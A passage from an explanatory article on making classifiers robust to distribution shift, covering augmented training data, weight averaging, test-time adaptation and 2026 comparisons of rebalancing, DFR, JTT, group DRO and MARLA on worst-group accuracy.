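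These disputes are mainly about how to credit research methods. A developer can use any pretrained model and may not need to treat the new domain as unseen. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that someone who wants to classify cartoons could label a few. DomainBed may also have a flaw that Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues found in many benchmarks, where the shift does not make spurious features harmful enough to penalise a classifier for using them.

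### More varied data, averaged weights and adaptation

A developer who knows nothing specific about the shift can still add variety to the training data, as Kaushik and colleagues did with revised film reviews. For images, Robert Geirhos and colleagues made Stylized ImageNet in 2018 by replacing the textures in photographs while keeping the shapes. Kirichenko and colleagues list these accuracies for a ResNet-50:

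| Training images | ImageNet | Artistic renditions (ImageNet-R) | Damaged images (ImageNet-C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 76.0% | 23.8% | 39.8% |
| Stylised | 60.3% | 26.9% | 38.1% |
| Both | 74.6% | 27.6% | 45.7% |
| Both, then photographs again | 76.8% | 25.6% | 42.3% |

Training on both kinds of image raised scores on the shifted tests by 3.8 and 5.9 points and lowered the score on the original test by 1.4. A final round of training on photographs removed the loss but also some of the gain. Extra data can also do harm, as happened when Zech and colleagues combined data from hospitals with very different rates of pneumonia.

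Weight averaging is a way to keep some of the breadth that a pretrained model loses in fine-tuning. The developer takes the weights before and after fine-tuning and uses a point between them:

$$\theta=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{pretrained}}+\alpha\,\theta_{\text{fine-tuned}}$$

For a linear classifier, averaging the weights of the pretrained and fine-tuned models is the same as averaging their scores. For example, if a positive score means "cat" and the pretrained model gives a sketch of a cat +3 while the fine-tuned one gives it −1, an equal average gives +1, which is correct. This is only approximately true for deep networks, and the method works best when fine-tuning has not changed the weights too much. Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues reported in 2021 that it raised accuracy on five shifted versions of ImageNet by 4 to 6 points over earlier methods, and accuracy on ImageNet itself by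 1.6 points. The method requires a pretrained model that can already do the task to some extent.

Test-time adaptation instead adjusts the model when the new inputs arrive. In Li and Shelhamer's experiments, Tent gained 3.6 points on damaged CIFAR-10 images but made the model worse at rejecting unknown classes. Tent makes predictions more confident, so it helps if most of them are already right. It has no mechanism for correcting a network that confidently classifies birds by their backgrounds.

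### Comparisons from 2026

Recent tests have mostly confirmed that simple rebalancing is hard to beat when the developer knows what causes the problem. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (Tan, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 methods on three text datasets, each combining two sources. In training, the positive label was four times as common in one source as in the other, and the main test reversed this. With both sources and both labels equally common overall, a classifier that learned to guess the label from the source alone would be right 80% of the time in training and 20% in the test.

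| Method | Average worst-group accuracy on the reversed data |
|---|---|
| ERM | 57% |
| Discarding examples until sources and labels are balanced | 65% |
| Repeating examples until they are balanced | 64% |
| DFR | 60% |
| IRM | 59% |
| Group DRO | 57% |

Even with balancing, worst-group accuracy was only 47% on one dataset, where the task was to predict deaths from hospital notes. Tan and colleagues tested only two sources at a time. Discarding examples to balance many sources, some of them rare, could leave too few to train on.

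Methods that do not require group labels for training often use them to choose settings, and can fail without them. Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, removed group labels from both steps. Worst-group accuracies in percent were:

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | Toxic comments | MultiNLI | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
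| ERM | 69.1 | 57.6 | 63.2 | 66.4 | 41.7 |
| Just Train Twice (JTT) | 71.2 | 48.3 | 51.0 | 65.1 | 60.4 |
| DFR | 89.0 | 73.7 | 64.4 | 63.8 | 75.8 |
| Diverse Prototypical Ensembles | 91.0 | 81.9 | 69.9 | 69.3 | – |
| MARLA | 90.1 | 82.8 | 71.6 | 69.7 | 75.3 |

JTT trains a second network with extra weight on the examples the first network got wrong. With group labels for tuning, its published scores on the first four datasets were 86.7%, 81.1%, 69.3% and 72.6%. Without those labels, it did worse than ERM on three of the four. On a registry of heart patients, its worst-group accuracy was 67.2%, compared with 93.3% for ERM.

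MARLA is the researchers' own method, so independent tests may be less favourable. It finds the directions in the network's features along which poorly predicted examples vary most, and corrects the last layer only in those directions. Its gains over ERM without group labels range from about one point on the heart registry, which is within the margin of error, to 34 points on chest X-rays, but average accuracy on the X-rays fell from 88.6% to 79.6%.

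Gourabathina and colleagues prove that applying group DRO to an incomplete list of groups can make accuracy on the missing group worse than under ERM. But when they tuned methods for toxic comments using only mentions of Muslims and tested on all the identity groups, group DRO scored 63.3% in the worst group and ERM 48.0%. They also found that older methods could be the better choice when every relevant group was available for tuning. On CelebA, GIC, which infers the groups by comparing datasets, reached 89.4% in the worst group, and MARLA reached 85.0%.
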